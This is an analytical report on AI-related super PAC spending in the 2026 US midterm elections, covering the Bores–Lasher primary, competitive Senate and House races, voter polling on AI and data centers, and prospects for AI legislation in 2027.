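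The polls show even less about June, when most of the money arrived. The last published poll, from Emerson, had Lasher two points ahead with a third of voters undecided, and Lasher won by four. Safety groups spent well over $10 million between that poll and the election, and Bores gained no ground on Lasher. The spending may have kept Bores from falling further behind, since Think Big was also spending heavily and Bloomberg's money was supporting Lasher. The poll's margin of error was almost five points, so it can't show whether the spending helped.

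### Whether Leading the Future beat Bores

Bores, the network's target, lost to Lasher narrowly enough that the network's ads could have made the difference. Bores would have won if about 2,150 people, or 2 percent of those who voted, had chosen him instead of Lasher. Think Big spent about $76 for each person who voted, and it is quite plausible that an ad linking a Democrat to ICE could shift 2 percent of the vote in a Manhattan primary.

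Lasher also had the support of Nadler and Hochul and $10 million from Bloomberg. Prediction markets already favored him strongly in March, when the AI groups had spent only about $2.5 million. Bores might well have lost to him even without any AI super PACs.

Calvin found it telling that Leading the Future did not celebrate. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he told Axios. That reads too much into the group's silence, because its donors had become an issue in the race and it had good reason to avoid attention, whatever it believed about its ads.

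Even if the ads defeated Bores, the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg reports that Lasher pledged after his victory to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In an interview during the campaign, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed.

So Leading the Future could benefit only through the effect on other politicians. Molly White told NPR before the result that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the winning side would use its victory "as sort of a threat towards other candidates." Bores, while still seeking votes, wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in close races to avoid the subject of AI, but he gave no names. Other politicians could also see, however, that the attacks had brought him $19 million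 of help.

### What the safety groups got for their money

Public First spent $15 million on Bores, about nine times what it spent supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won in North Carolina.

A week before the vote, the network's co-founder Brad Carson told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too," adding, "We win either way." That was accurate as far as votes in Congress go, but it raises the question of why the network spent so much to choose between two candidates it liked.

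The best explanation for the spending is that it was meant to protect legislators who sponsor AI laws. If Leading the Future could target one of them unopposed, the next might decide that a safety bill wasn't worth the trouble. On this view, Public First had to support Bores however good Lasher was, and future sponsors can expect its help even though Bores lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that Public First had also hoped to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion."

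The safety groups' spending may also have hurt Bores. He began the race as an underdog attacked by Trump's donors, which helps a candidate in a Manhattan primary. Once the safety groups were outspending those donors by more than two to one, his rivals could describe him as one company's candidate. Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and that this had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. Bores replied that teachers, tech workers and activists were on his side, and that the contest was between ideologies, not companies. His reply was largely fair, but it was harder to make while Anthropic's chief executive and a crypto billionaire were paying for ads.

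The race made AI more prominent in New York politics and gave both networks national coverage. It is less certain how much AI mattered to voters. Rogelberg cites national polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. Lasher and Bores agreed on AI, so voters who cared about it had little reason to prefer one over the other.

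## Where the general-election money went and who won

Neither of the big AI networks again spent close to what it had spent in New York. On October 29, five days before the election, Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The analysis used FEC records for the spending and independent race ratings to identify contested races.

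Sledge's 5 percent figure seems to cover mainly Leading the Future and Public First. The two had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future had put another $7.4 million into general election races by October 26. Five percent of that $58 million is about $2.9 million, but Tomorrow Together alone had announced $4 million of ads in four swing districts. The figure therefore probably leaves out most of the money spent attacking Republicans.

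The share also depends heavily on how South Carolina's Senate race is classified. In mid-September, *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* (Wu, 2026) described the seat as widely considered reliably Republican, but by November White was listing it among the competitive races. If the race was safe in Sledge's ratings, counting it as contested would roughly double the 5 percent, even with the lowest published figure for Leading the Future's spending there.

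White reported that 72 percent of crypto and AI super PAC money went to competitive races, which appears to contradict Sledge's finding. Both can be right, because White's count includes primaries and crypto money. The Ohio and Nebraska Senate races and the New York primary made up almost 60 percent of the money in competitive races. Nearly all the money in the two Senate races was crypto money, and the New York primary was over by June.

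Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had held back because they realized the public had soured on AI. That is plausible for Leading the Future, which chose not to spend the tens of millions of dollars it had left. It is less plausible for Public First, whose supporters had argued from the start that money has more effect in primaries.

Either way, AI groups were minor spenders in November. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. White's $79 million for AI super PACs is about 2 percent of that, and much of it went to primaries.

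### The main races

Several post-election tallies classify primary spending by the general-election result, so they can count a primary win as a loss. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st district, and she won the nomination, but Gage counts the district as one of three competitive general-election races that the network entered and lost. The tables below therefore separate primaries from the general election.

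Most of the sums come from White, with some from Transformer's tracker and Stan. White calls a general-election race competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated it Toss-up or Lean. The Senate ratings date from October 20 and the House ratings from October 23, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. White counts all seven Senate races here as competitive.

| Senate race | AI group and side | Primary money | November money | Winner |
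|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | part of the total | $3.2–4.8 million, both stages | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Ohio (special) | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance against Jon Husted (R) | none known | part of Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million, plus Guardrails' ads | Sherrod Brown (D) |
| Kansas | Tomorrow Together against Roger Marshall (R) | none known | part of the same $2.5 million | Adam Hamilton (D) |
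| Kansas | Alliance for a Better Future for Marshall | none known | $81,000 | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Michigan | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | none known | just over $1 million | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | none known | $810,000 | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | none known | $171,000 | Josh Turek (D) |
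| Nebraska | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | none known | Pete Ricketts (R) |

A dash under "rating" in the House table means only that the race was not on White's election-night list, which covered crypto and AI money together.

| House district | AI group and side | Primary money | November money | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8 | You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D) | $977,000 | none known | competitive | Rutinel won |
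| Colorado 8 | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | none known | $600,000 | competitive | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | none known | competitive | Buckhout lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | none known | $612,000 | competitive | Buckhout lost |
| Montana 1 | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | none known | $590,000 | competitive | Flint lost |
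| Arizona 1 | Guardrails Alliance against Jay Feely (R) | none known | part of $1.2 million | competitive | Feely lost |
| Alabama 2 | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | none known | competitive | Marques lost |
| Texas 35 | Public First for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | $1.49 million, nearly all | little or none | – | De La Cruz lost |
| Florida 25 | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $1.6 million, including ads against a rival | little or none | – | Singer lost |
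| Florida 25 | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | n/a | n/a | – | Moskowitz won |
| Ohio 7 | Public First for Brian Poindexter (D) | n/a | n/a | – | Poindexter won |
| Pennsylvania 7 | Public First for Bob Brooks (D) | n/a | n/a | – | Brooks won |
| California 11 | Public First for Scott Wiener (D) | n/a | $3 million gift to another super PAC, stage unclear | – | Wiener won |
| California 34 | Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (D) | none known | part of $1.2 million | two Democrats | Gomez lost |

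The $1.2 million is what Guardrails announced in October for its ads against Feely, Gomez and Flint together.

These results come from the Associated Press and other news reports and are not certified. On the morning of November 4, White still listed Montana's 1st, Arizona's 1st and California's 34th as too close to call, along with Michigan's 4th, a crypto race. Two days later, Gage listed Flint, Feely and Gomez as defeated. Gomez's loss has some separate support because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, attended a press conference after the election as a new member of Congress. California does not certify its results until mid-December.

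### South Carolina's Senate race

South Carolina was an unexpected place for AI money to matter. Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican nomination again in June and died about a month later. At President Trump's urging, the governor appointed Graham's sister Darline to the seat, according to AdImpact's *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis*. She then ran in a special primary for the full term and beat Representative Ralph Norman in a runoff on August 25.

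Lindsey Graham's main super PACs quickly moved to support his sister, News from the States reported. MAGA Inc. also spent about $827,000 to support her on the last day of the runoff, according to the Associated Press' *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham*. Norman complained about the outside money in his concession speech.

Graham had good reason to welcome outside help, because her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had been running for more than a year and had raised $10.8 million by the end of June. FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE*, a summary of Graham's campaign finances, lists receipts of $1.9 million. That is less than any published estimate of what Leading the Future spent on her, though later reports could raise the total. In October, CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* reported that a Republican super PAC was also backing her, putting $5 million into the race.

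The highest estimate of Leading the Future's spending is 50% above the lowest. Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million on November 6, and White counted nearly $4.1 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put it at $4.5 million, and Stan at $4.8 million. Timing can't explain the spread, because the lowest figure is the most recent.

The trackers appear to give different figures for American Mission, the network's Republican arm. Transformer lists $2.51 million in spending for Graham by Building the Future, the network's data center group. Subtracting that amount leaves about $0.7 million for American Mission in Transformer's total and about $2.3 million in Stan's. White's national total for American Mission is also higher than Transformer's figures allow, so Transformer has probably missed some of the group's reports or classified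 them differently.

Other differences in method could add to the gap. The FEC's totals for each candidate draw on committees' regular reports and leave out the 24- and 48-hour reports, so anyone relying on them would have missed many of the autumn ads until December. A tally for the whole Senate seat could also include money spent on Lindsey Graham, whom American Mission supported before his death. Rouhandeh counts "AI booster groups," which may include some outside the network. (Rouhandeh's article also gets Andrews' first name wrong and places Valerie Foushee of North Carolina in California, so its figure deserves less weight.)

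Even White's $4.1 million overstates spending on the November election, because it includes the August runoff. Building the Future's $2.51 million is the part most likely to have gone entirely to the general election, because the group entered the campaign late.

The choice of estimate also affects whether a common description of Leading the Future's autumn spending is accurate. Stan, citing *WIRED*, reports that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, "mostly on safe seats." If it spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina in the autumn and $590,000 on Flint in Montana, more than half of the $10 million went to two competitive races. Most of the seats were safe, but most of the money went to them only if the lower estimates are right or much of the South Carolina money was spent on the runoff.

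Data centers became a central issue in the race. Graham said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers," and Andrews set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com. Government That Works PAC, a group supporting Democratic Senate candidates, then ran an ad telling voters that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign." The charge was slightly inaccurate, since the network's money came mainly from investors and OpenAI's president, but a super PAC called Building the Future made it easy to believe. A *New York Times*/Siena poll on October 28 had the candidates tied at 48 percent, and Andrews went on to win the election.

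### Colorado's 8th district

The safety groups' clearest win in a close general election came in Colorado's 8th district, where Manny Rutinel, a Democrat and former state legislator, unseated one-term Republican Gabe Evans. In June, CBS News' *Progressive Manny Rutinel projected to win the Democratic primary* described the district as one of a handful of toss-ups in the country. The Associated Press reported Rutinel's victory in *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

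Safety groups spent almost $1.6 million in the district. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $977,000 helping Rutinel win the Democratic primary, and Public First spent $600,000 against Evans in the general election. Counting the full amount as general-election spending makes that effort look more than twice as large as it was.

Leading the Future stayed out of the Colorado race, so the two networks did not oppose each other as they had in New York. White lists it among the few competitive races won by "their side", meaning crypto and AI money combined, but notes that the industry's other super PACs would hardly see Rutinel's victory as theirs.

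The ads against Evans were unusual for Public First, whose other known attacks came in primaries. Its nonprofit was also running ads that praised Republicans who had backed AI guardrails. Republicans considering working with the network could see that it would praise some of them and try to unseat others. That gives them a reason to take the network seriously, though it is hard to say whether it makes them more or less cooperative.

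### California's 11th district

Public First gave $3 million to another super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the author of California's frontier AI law, in San Francisco, which made its support less visible. That is more than the network spent on any other candidate except Alex Bores, and roughly twice what it spent on De La Cruz, the Republican on whom it spent the most.

A gift like this is easy to miss because the second super PAC buys the ads, puts its own name on them and reports the spending to the FEC. Anyone adding up Public First's own ads would find nothing for Wiener, and would count the $3 million as AI money only if they also tracked the second group. Gage counts Wiener's victory in Public First's record but doesn't give a sum.

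The seat was safe for Democrats, so the money could affect only which Democrat won it. The super PAC's ads supported a candidate whose campaign had also received donations directly from Anthropic's staff.

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $8.2 million attacking Bores but bought no ads attacking Wiener, who was elected to Congress. The difference is striking for a network that wanted to discourage state AI laws, because both men had sponsored frontier AI laws and New York had rewritten Bores' bill to follow California's.

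### The other Senate races

Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans, spent about $2.1 million on four Senate candidates, and all four lost. Gage treats the group as an ally of Leading the Future, not as part of it. Susan Collins' defeat in Maine was the most surprising of the four, since she had held her seat for decades. The group spent the most in Michigan, just over $1 million on Mike Rogers, who had already narrowly lost a Senate race in 2024.

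Its ad in Kansas talked about AI, which most AI super PACs avoided doing. The ad praised the technology and accused Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and similar politicians of wanting to control it "for their benefit." A single $81,000 purchase in a Senate race is too little evidence to tell whether an openly pro-AI message can win votes in a conservative state, especially since Tomorrow Together was advertising against the same candidate.

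White's election-night entries for Ohio and Kansas mention neither Tomorrow Together nor Guardrails, though safety groups had been active in both states. In Ohio, their ads were a small addition to a race that had already drawn $64 million in crypto money on Husted's behalf. Even so, Rouhandeh found that AI-skeptic groups had spent more against Husted than against any other candidate in the country.

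Husted was an awkward target on AI because his record was mixed. He had welcomed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop consumers and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that AI data centers need. In 2025 he had also voted to remove the ban on state AI laws. The race mattered to Democrats for reasons that had little to do with AI.

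AI companies and executives also gave directly to campaigns in races where no AI super PAC bought ads. Citation Needed lists $231,300 for Dan Sullivan, the Republican senator from Alaska; $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader; and $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker. In North Carolina's Senate race, donors linked to the industry gave $99,500 to the Democrat, Roy Cooper, and $37,000 to the Republican, Michael Whatley. Giving to both sides looks more like an attempt to stay on good terms with whoever wins than to change the result.

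Some of these gifts went to Republican incumbents who lost. Zach Nunn of Iowa received $146,751, and Mike Lawler of New York received $68,531.

### Each group's record by party

The table covers the candidates discussed above, plus Public First's candidate in Texas, Alexandra Mealer, and the four House Republicans whom Tomorrow Together opposed. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

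| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (supported) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (supported) | 1 of 2 won | 0 of 4 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future (supported) | none | 0 of 4 won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (opposed) | 1 of 1 lost | 9 of 9 lost |

Leading the Future's row includes Gomez and Feely, whom it endorsed. Gage counts only three competitive November races for the network, those of Graham, Flint and Buckhout, and all three candidates lost. The known money for Buckhout went to her primary. Gage mentions Moskowitz's victory in Florida separately.

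Florida's 25th district was one of the few places where the two big networks supported opposing nominees. Public First helped Scott Singer win the Republican nomination, but he lost to Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, which favors light regulation.

Public First's Republican arm did well in the primaries but badly in November, with largely the same candidates. De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer all won their nominations, then lost to Democrats. The network spent about $5 million to help them, including ads against their rivals, which was nearly two-thirds of the arm's spending on candidates. Marques lost even though his state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans. Ricketts was the exception in Gage's summary, and Public First had spent little on him, all of it in his primary.

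That summary leaves out two other Republicans the network helped in primaries, Celeste Maloy in Utah and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Both seem likely to have won in such conservative places, but even then most of the seven would have lost.

The network's Democratic record looks perfect but involved little advertising outside New York. Public First's Democratic arm spent $3.5 million on candidates outside the state, and its known spending on Foushee, Colin Allred and the campaigns against Jesse Jackson Jr. and Evans accounts for essentially all of that. Its support for Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, whose victories count toward the record, must therefore have been small or come by another route, such as the nonprofit's issue ads.

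Guardrails and Tomorrow Together had a perfect record in November but not over the whole cycle. Guardrails had supported Bores, who lost. It also spent $35,000 against Dan Koh in a Massachusetts Democratic primary where, according to White, Koh led by 15 to 20 points. Leading the Future was spending about $700,000 to support Koh, so opposing him fit Guardrails' plan to follow the network's money, even into a race it had little chance of influencing.

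In White's count of competitive races, the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. In three of the nine, in Ohio, Wisconsin and Texas, only crypto groups had backed the loser. AI groups had backed the losing candidate in the other six, though in Alabama only in the primary.

AI groups mostly ran ads supporting candidates. By White's figures, about a fifth of their money paid for attacks, compared with 68 percent of all outside spending in Semblen's count. If White left out Tomorrow Together's ads, including them would raise the AI groups' attack share somewhat. The attacks that helped Republicans came to $838,000, exactly the amount Public First spent against two other Republicans in primaries, Daniel Franzese in Florida and Briscoe Cain in Texas. So although safety groups attacked Republicans in the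 autumn, no AI super PAC in White's count appears to have bought ads attacking their Democratic opponents.

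## Whether the money changed results or policy

AI money could have changed who won in 2026, what candidates were willing to say about AI, or which laws the next Congress passes, and it could have changed one of these without changing the others.

The two camps were arguing over credit before the election. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, October 30, 2026) described safety groups releasing new analyses and ads almost daily to show that AI would influence votes. Industry-backed groups replied that people didn't hate AI enough for that, and that their opponents were trying to take credit for other people's wins. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, but Stan reports that after the election the group called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

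### The Democratic wave

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. By the morning after the election, they had also flipped at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where they had last won a Senate race in 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). NBC exit polls found that voters worried most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

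A swing that broad would have defeated many Republicans whatever AI groups did. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are known to have opposed seven Republican House candidates. Even if each of their seven defeats gave Democrats a new seat, more than 30 other seats changed hands without either group's ads.

### The "11 for 11" record

The record that Gage gives for the two groups, citing Politico, counts Jon Husted twice, so it covers ten candidates.

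If each of the ten candidates had a 60 percent chance of losing without the ads, and the results were independent of one another, the chance that all ten would lose is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. Under those assumptions, the ads probably had some effect.

But election results are not independent, because a national swing toward Democrats hurts every Republican at once. Suppose half of all possible elections favor Democrats, and each of the ten has a 95 percent chance of losing in those elections and a 25 percent chance in the rest. The average chance of losing is still 60 percent, but all ten now lose about 30 percent of the time, roughly 50 times as often as they would if the results were independent.

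A swing between the parties can't explain Jimmy Gomez's defeat, because he is a Democrat who lost to another Democrat. Counting his race separately lowers the figure to 19 percent.

| Assumption, with no effect from the ads | Chance that all ten lose |
|---|---|
| Each has a 60% chance of losing, independently | 0.6% |
| 60% on average, with one swing affecting all ten | 30% |
| The same, but Gomez's race is independent | 19% |
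| Each has a 90% chance of losing, independently | 35% |

The 95 and 25 percent figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the true odds. The bottom row may be the fairest for a reader who already knows what kind of year it was, at least for the nine Republicans. The groups also chose their targets, and Tomorrow Together's four House Republicans held swing seats that were among the most likely in the country to flip in a good Democratic year.

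Nearly every House Republican had voted for the budget bill that Tomorrow Together used in its ads, so a better test would compare the four targets' margins with those of Republicans in similar seats who cast the same vote but faced no such ads. If the four targets lost noticeably more ground than the others, that would suggest the ads had some effect. But with only four districts, even a real effect of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from chance local differences.

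### What research on campaign advertising predicts

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) draws on 49 field experiments, 40 by earlier researchers and nine by Kalla and Broockman. In a typical experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit, call or send mail. Researchers then ask both the voters it chose and those it didn't contact whom they support. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference between them beyond random noise is the effect of the contact.

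Kalla and Broockman found that campaign messages had an average effect of zero in general elections, both in 40 older experiments and in nine new ones. Most people can go by the party label in November, and one more message rarely changes their vote. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure contests, where party labels don't help voters choose.

They also found two exceptions in general elections. Contact long before the vote persuaded people when researchers measured the effect straight away, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign put unusual effort into finding voters whom that information could persuade. The second exception is close to Tomorrow Together's strategy of telling people that their representative had voted to ban state AI laws. The group had an unpopular position to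 publicize, but it is less clear that it had done the slow work of finding the right voters, and a late burst of advertising would be an odd way to do that.

Few of those experiments tested television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied TV ads from 2000 to 2018 in races for president, the Senate, the House, governor, attorney general and state treasurer. The ads were not assigned at random, so the researchers used two methods in place of an experiment. They checked whether a party's vote grew more in places where its advantage in ads had grown. They also compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of the border between two TV markets, where similar people see different numbers of ads.

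Ads affected the vote, mainly by changing people's minds rather than by bringing more supporters to the polls. The effects were much larger in lower-profile races than in presidential ones.

Both studies found bigger effects where voters had less information, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The remaining disagreement may come from their methods. A field experiment can easily miss an effect of a fraction of a point. Comparing counties can detect an effect that small, but if parties advertise most where they are already gaining, what looks like the effect of a party's ads could be its rising popularity. The TV border comparison reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

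This suggests looking for the effects of AI money first in primaries, especially those where only one group was advertising heavily. In Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's analysis, the effect of ads depends on one side's advantage over the other, and in New York's 12th district both sides were spending millions. If ads move one point of the vote from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by two points, so the ads decide the race only if the margin was smaller than that. Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina was that close. Ads may well have worked in some of the Republican primaries too, but several of the winners lost in November, so the money did not put them in Congress.

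### What voters said about AI

Polls gave very different answers about how much AI mattered to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both report exit polls in which a majority said AI weighed heavily with them.

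| Poll | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | most important issue for their vote, free choice | AI or data centers, under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, October | most important issue facing the country | AI data centers, 3% | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | what drove their vote | AI, 1% | Mills |
| NBC exit poll | whether it was a crucial or major factor | 56% | Gage |
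| CBS News exit poll | whether it was a major factor | over half | CBS News |

Differences between the questions explain most of the gap, because a voter can name only one top issue but can call half a dozen things major factors. Someone who voted over the cost of living might well call data centers a major factor too, since the main complaint about them is that they raise electricity bills. That voter would be counted in the 56 percent but in none of the low figures.

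It is also a little unclear what the 56 percent refers to. Gage, citing Politico, says "AI and data centers." Reason says the NBC question was about "AI data centers," and CBS News uses the same words for its own question. If the question was only about the buildings, the result isn't direct evidence of whether voters wanted safety tests for frontier models, which the safety networks wanted from Congress.

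Calling something a major factor does not mean that it changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having a data center in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) claims in its title that the issue affected the results. In a Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, voters in battleground areas favored Democrats on data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Democrats led on almost every issue that year, so this lead isn't good evidence that data centers helped them.

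Some evidence even points the other way. *Reason* cites an analysis posted the day after the election in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Strategists in both parties had told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with little contrast to draw. Alternatively, the candidates who tried the message may have been running in harder places. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

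### Whether opinion moved without the money

Local ballot measures show voters' views of data centers more clearly than candidate races do, because people voted on the issue directly. Of 41 measures on November 3, 40 went against the industry. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction, according to Mills. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

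The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. The day after the vote, Reason counted two exceptions, but the later tally has one.

Towns usually hold such a vote because residents have already organized, so 40 out of 41 overstates how the whole country would vote, though not how widely the feeling was shared in those towns. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the *Newsweek* webinar Mills covered that he saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

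The AI networks' known spending went to candidates and issue ads, not to these local campaigns. The timing also makes it hard to credit them with the shift in opinion. A September 2025 poll found that only 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center nearby, and Fortune (2025) reported on November 5 that opposition to data centers seemed to have mattered in that month's state elections. Public First was just being founded then, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm did not run its first ad until December.

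Opposition kept growing after that, but the two big networks contributed little to it. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that their TV and digital ads largely avoided AI. Guardrails and Tomorrow Together did discuss AI, but mostly in October. By then, the Associated Press had reported that community opposition had "transformed the midterm election landscape" (Levy, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, 2026). A national poll in September had also found people more worried about AI's environmental effects than a year earlier (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

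Public First Action's issue ads are a partial exception because they discussed AI guardrails, but they are a poor explanation for why a town in Ohio would vote against a data center.

Other explanations fit better. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects the backlash to inequality and distrust of the tech billionaires behind AI, and calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the webinar that the voters he heard from were angry less about any particular thing AI had done than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works."

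### What candidates were willing to say

The hardest effect to check is whether fear of Leading the Future kept politicians quiet, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record of that decision. The most direct evidence is Alex Bores' claim that Democratic leaders told candidates in close races to avoid AI, but he gave no names.

Many candidates criticized the industry in general, so if the spending was meant to prevent that, it failed. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against tech companies or data centers, according to the Semafor report. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed published a plan for regulation and public ownership of AI while he was still competing for the Democratic Senate nomination, and said he wasn't afraid that AI companies would retaliate, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher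 Than Bernie’s*. He later called for a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, and by the end of the campaign, which he won, he was calling AI the most important issue, according to Curi.

El-Sayed is weak evidence about candidates in general, because he was campaigning with Bernie Sanders and would probably have said much the same without AI super PACs. Governors who had to appeal to a wider electorate are better evidence. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen the governors' private polls. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found hard-line positions on data centers in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of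 Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

However, data centers are an easy target, and a candidate could attack a local project every day while keeping quiet about frontier models. Leading the Future was formed mainly to stop laws on those models, like New York's RAISE Act, which is the one useful case for judging whether the money affected such laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it a month after the network targeted Bores. The threat may have encouraged the changes that brought the Act closer to California's law, but ordinary lobbying or Hochul's own preferences could explain them just as well. The primary that followed sent another of the Act's co-sponsors to Congress.

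The evidence that safety money emboldened candidates is about as weak. The money rewarded several politicians for positions they had already taken. Bores and Scott Wiener wrote AI laws before Public First existed, and Manny Rutinel had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. Whether the money will encourage others depends on what state legislators do in 2027, when they take up the next round of bills knowing that one sponsor attracted $19 million in support and still lost a race for Congress.

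Voters and politicians also seem to have influenced the super PACs. Sledge reported in late October that the AI groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future's late support for a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act looks like an attempt to stay on good terms with people who would support regulation regardless.

The election may change how much lawmakers fear these groups. White argues that crypto's super PACs owe much of their power in Congress to lawmakers' belief that they always win. The same logic applies to AI groups, even if the belief is false. Guardrails' "11 for 11" record is very little evidence of whether its ads moved votes, but a nervous member of Congress in a swing seat probably won't examine it that closely.

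### What Congress may do in 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January. According to Franzen, that lets them investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block the president's nominees. Hearings are the most certain result because they don't need the president's signature. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would bring AI companies' chief executives before Congress if they won the House, Hashim and colleagues reported.

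The most optimistic forecast for new AI law comes from Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer the morning after the election. Hashim expected a bill to pass in the first few months of 2027 that would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). The new bill would set tough safety standards, require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and override fewer state laws. Hashim thought Congress might even consider a moratorium on data centers or strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not careless.

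To support this argument, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, so they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and that Republicans were already beginning to break with President Trump over the defeat.

Trump would still have to sign the bill or let it become law. Hashim thinks he might, mainly because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who tied him to the AI industry. Hashim also expected AI companies to soften their opposition, because they will not want to antagonize Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2029. The second reason seems stronger, since the first is a guess about Trump's psychology. But Reason magazine describes Trump as perhaps the only national politician who still had good things to say about data centers during the campaign, which counts against both reasons.

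Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Hashim's highest estimate gave Democrats 261 House seats. Even with that many and 56 senators, they would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, compared with four Republicans to get a bill to the president's desk.

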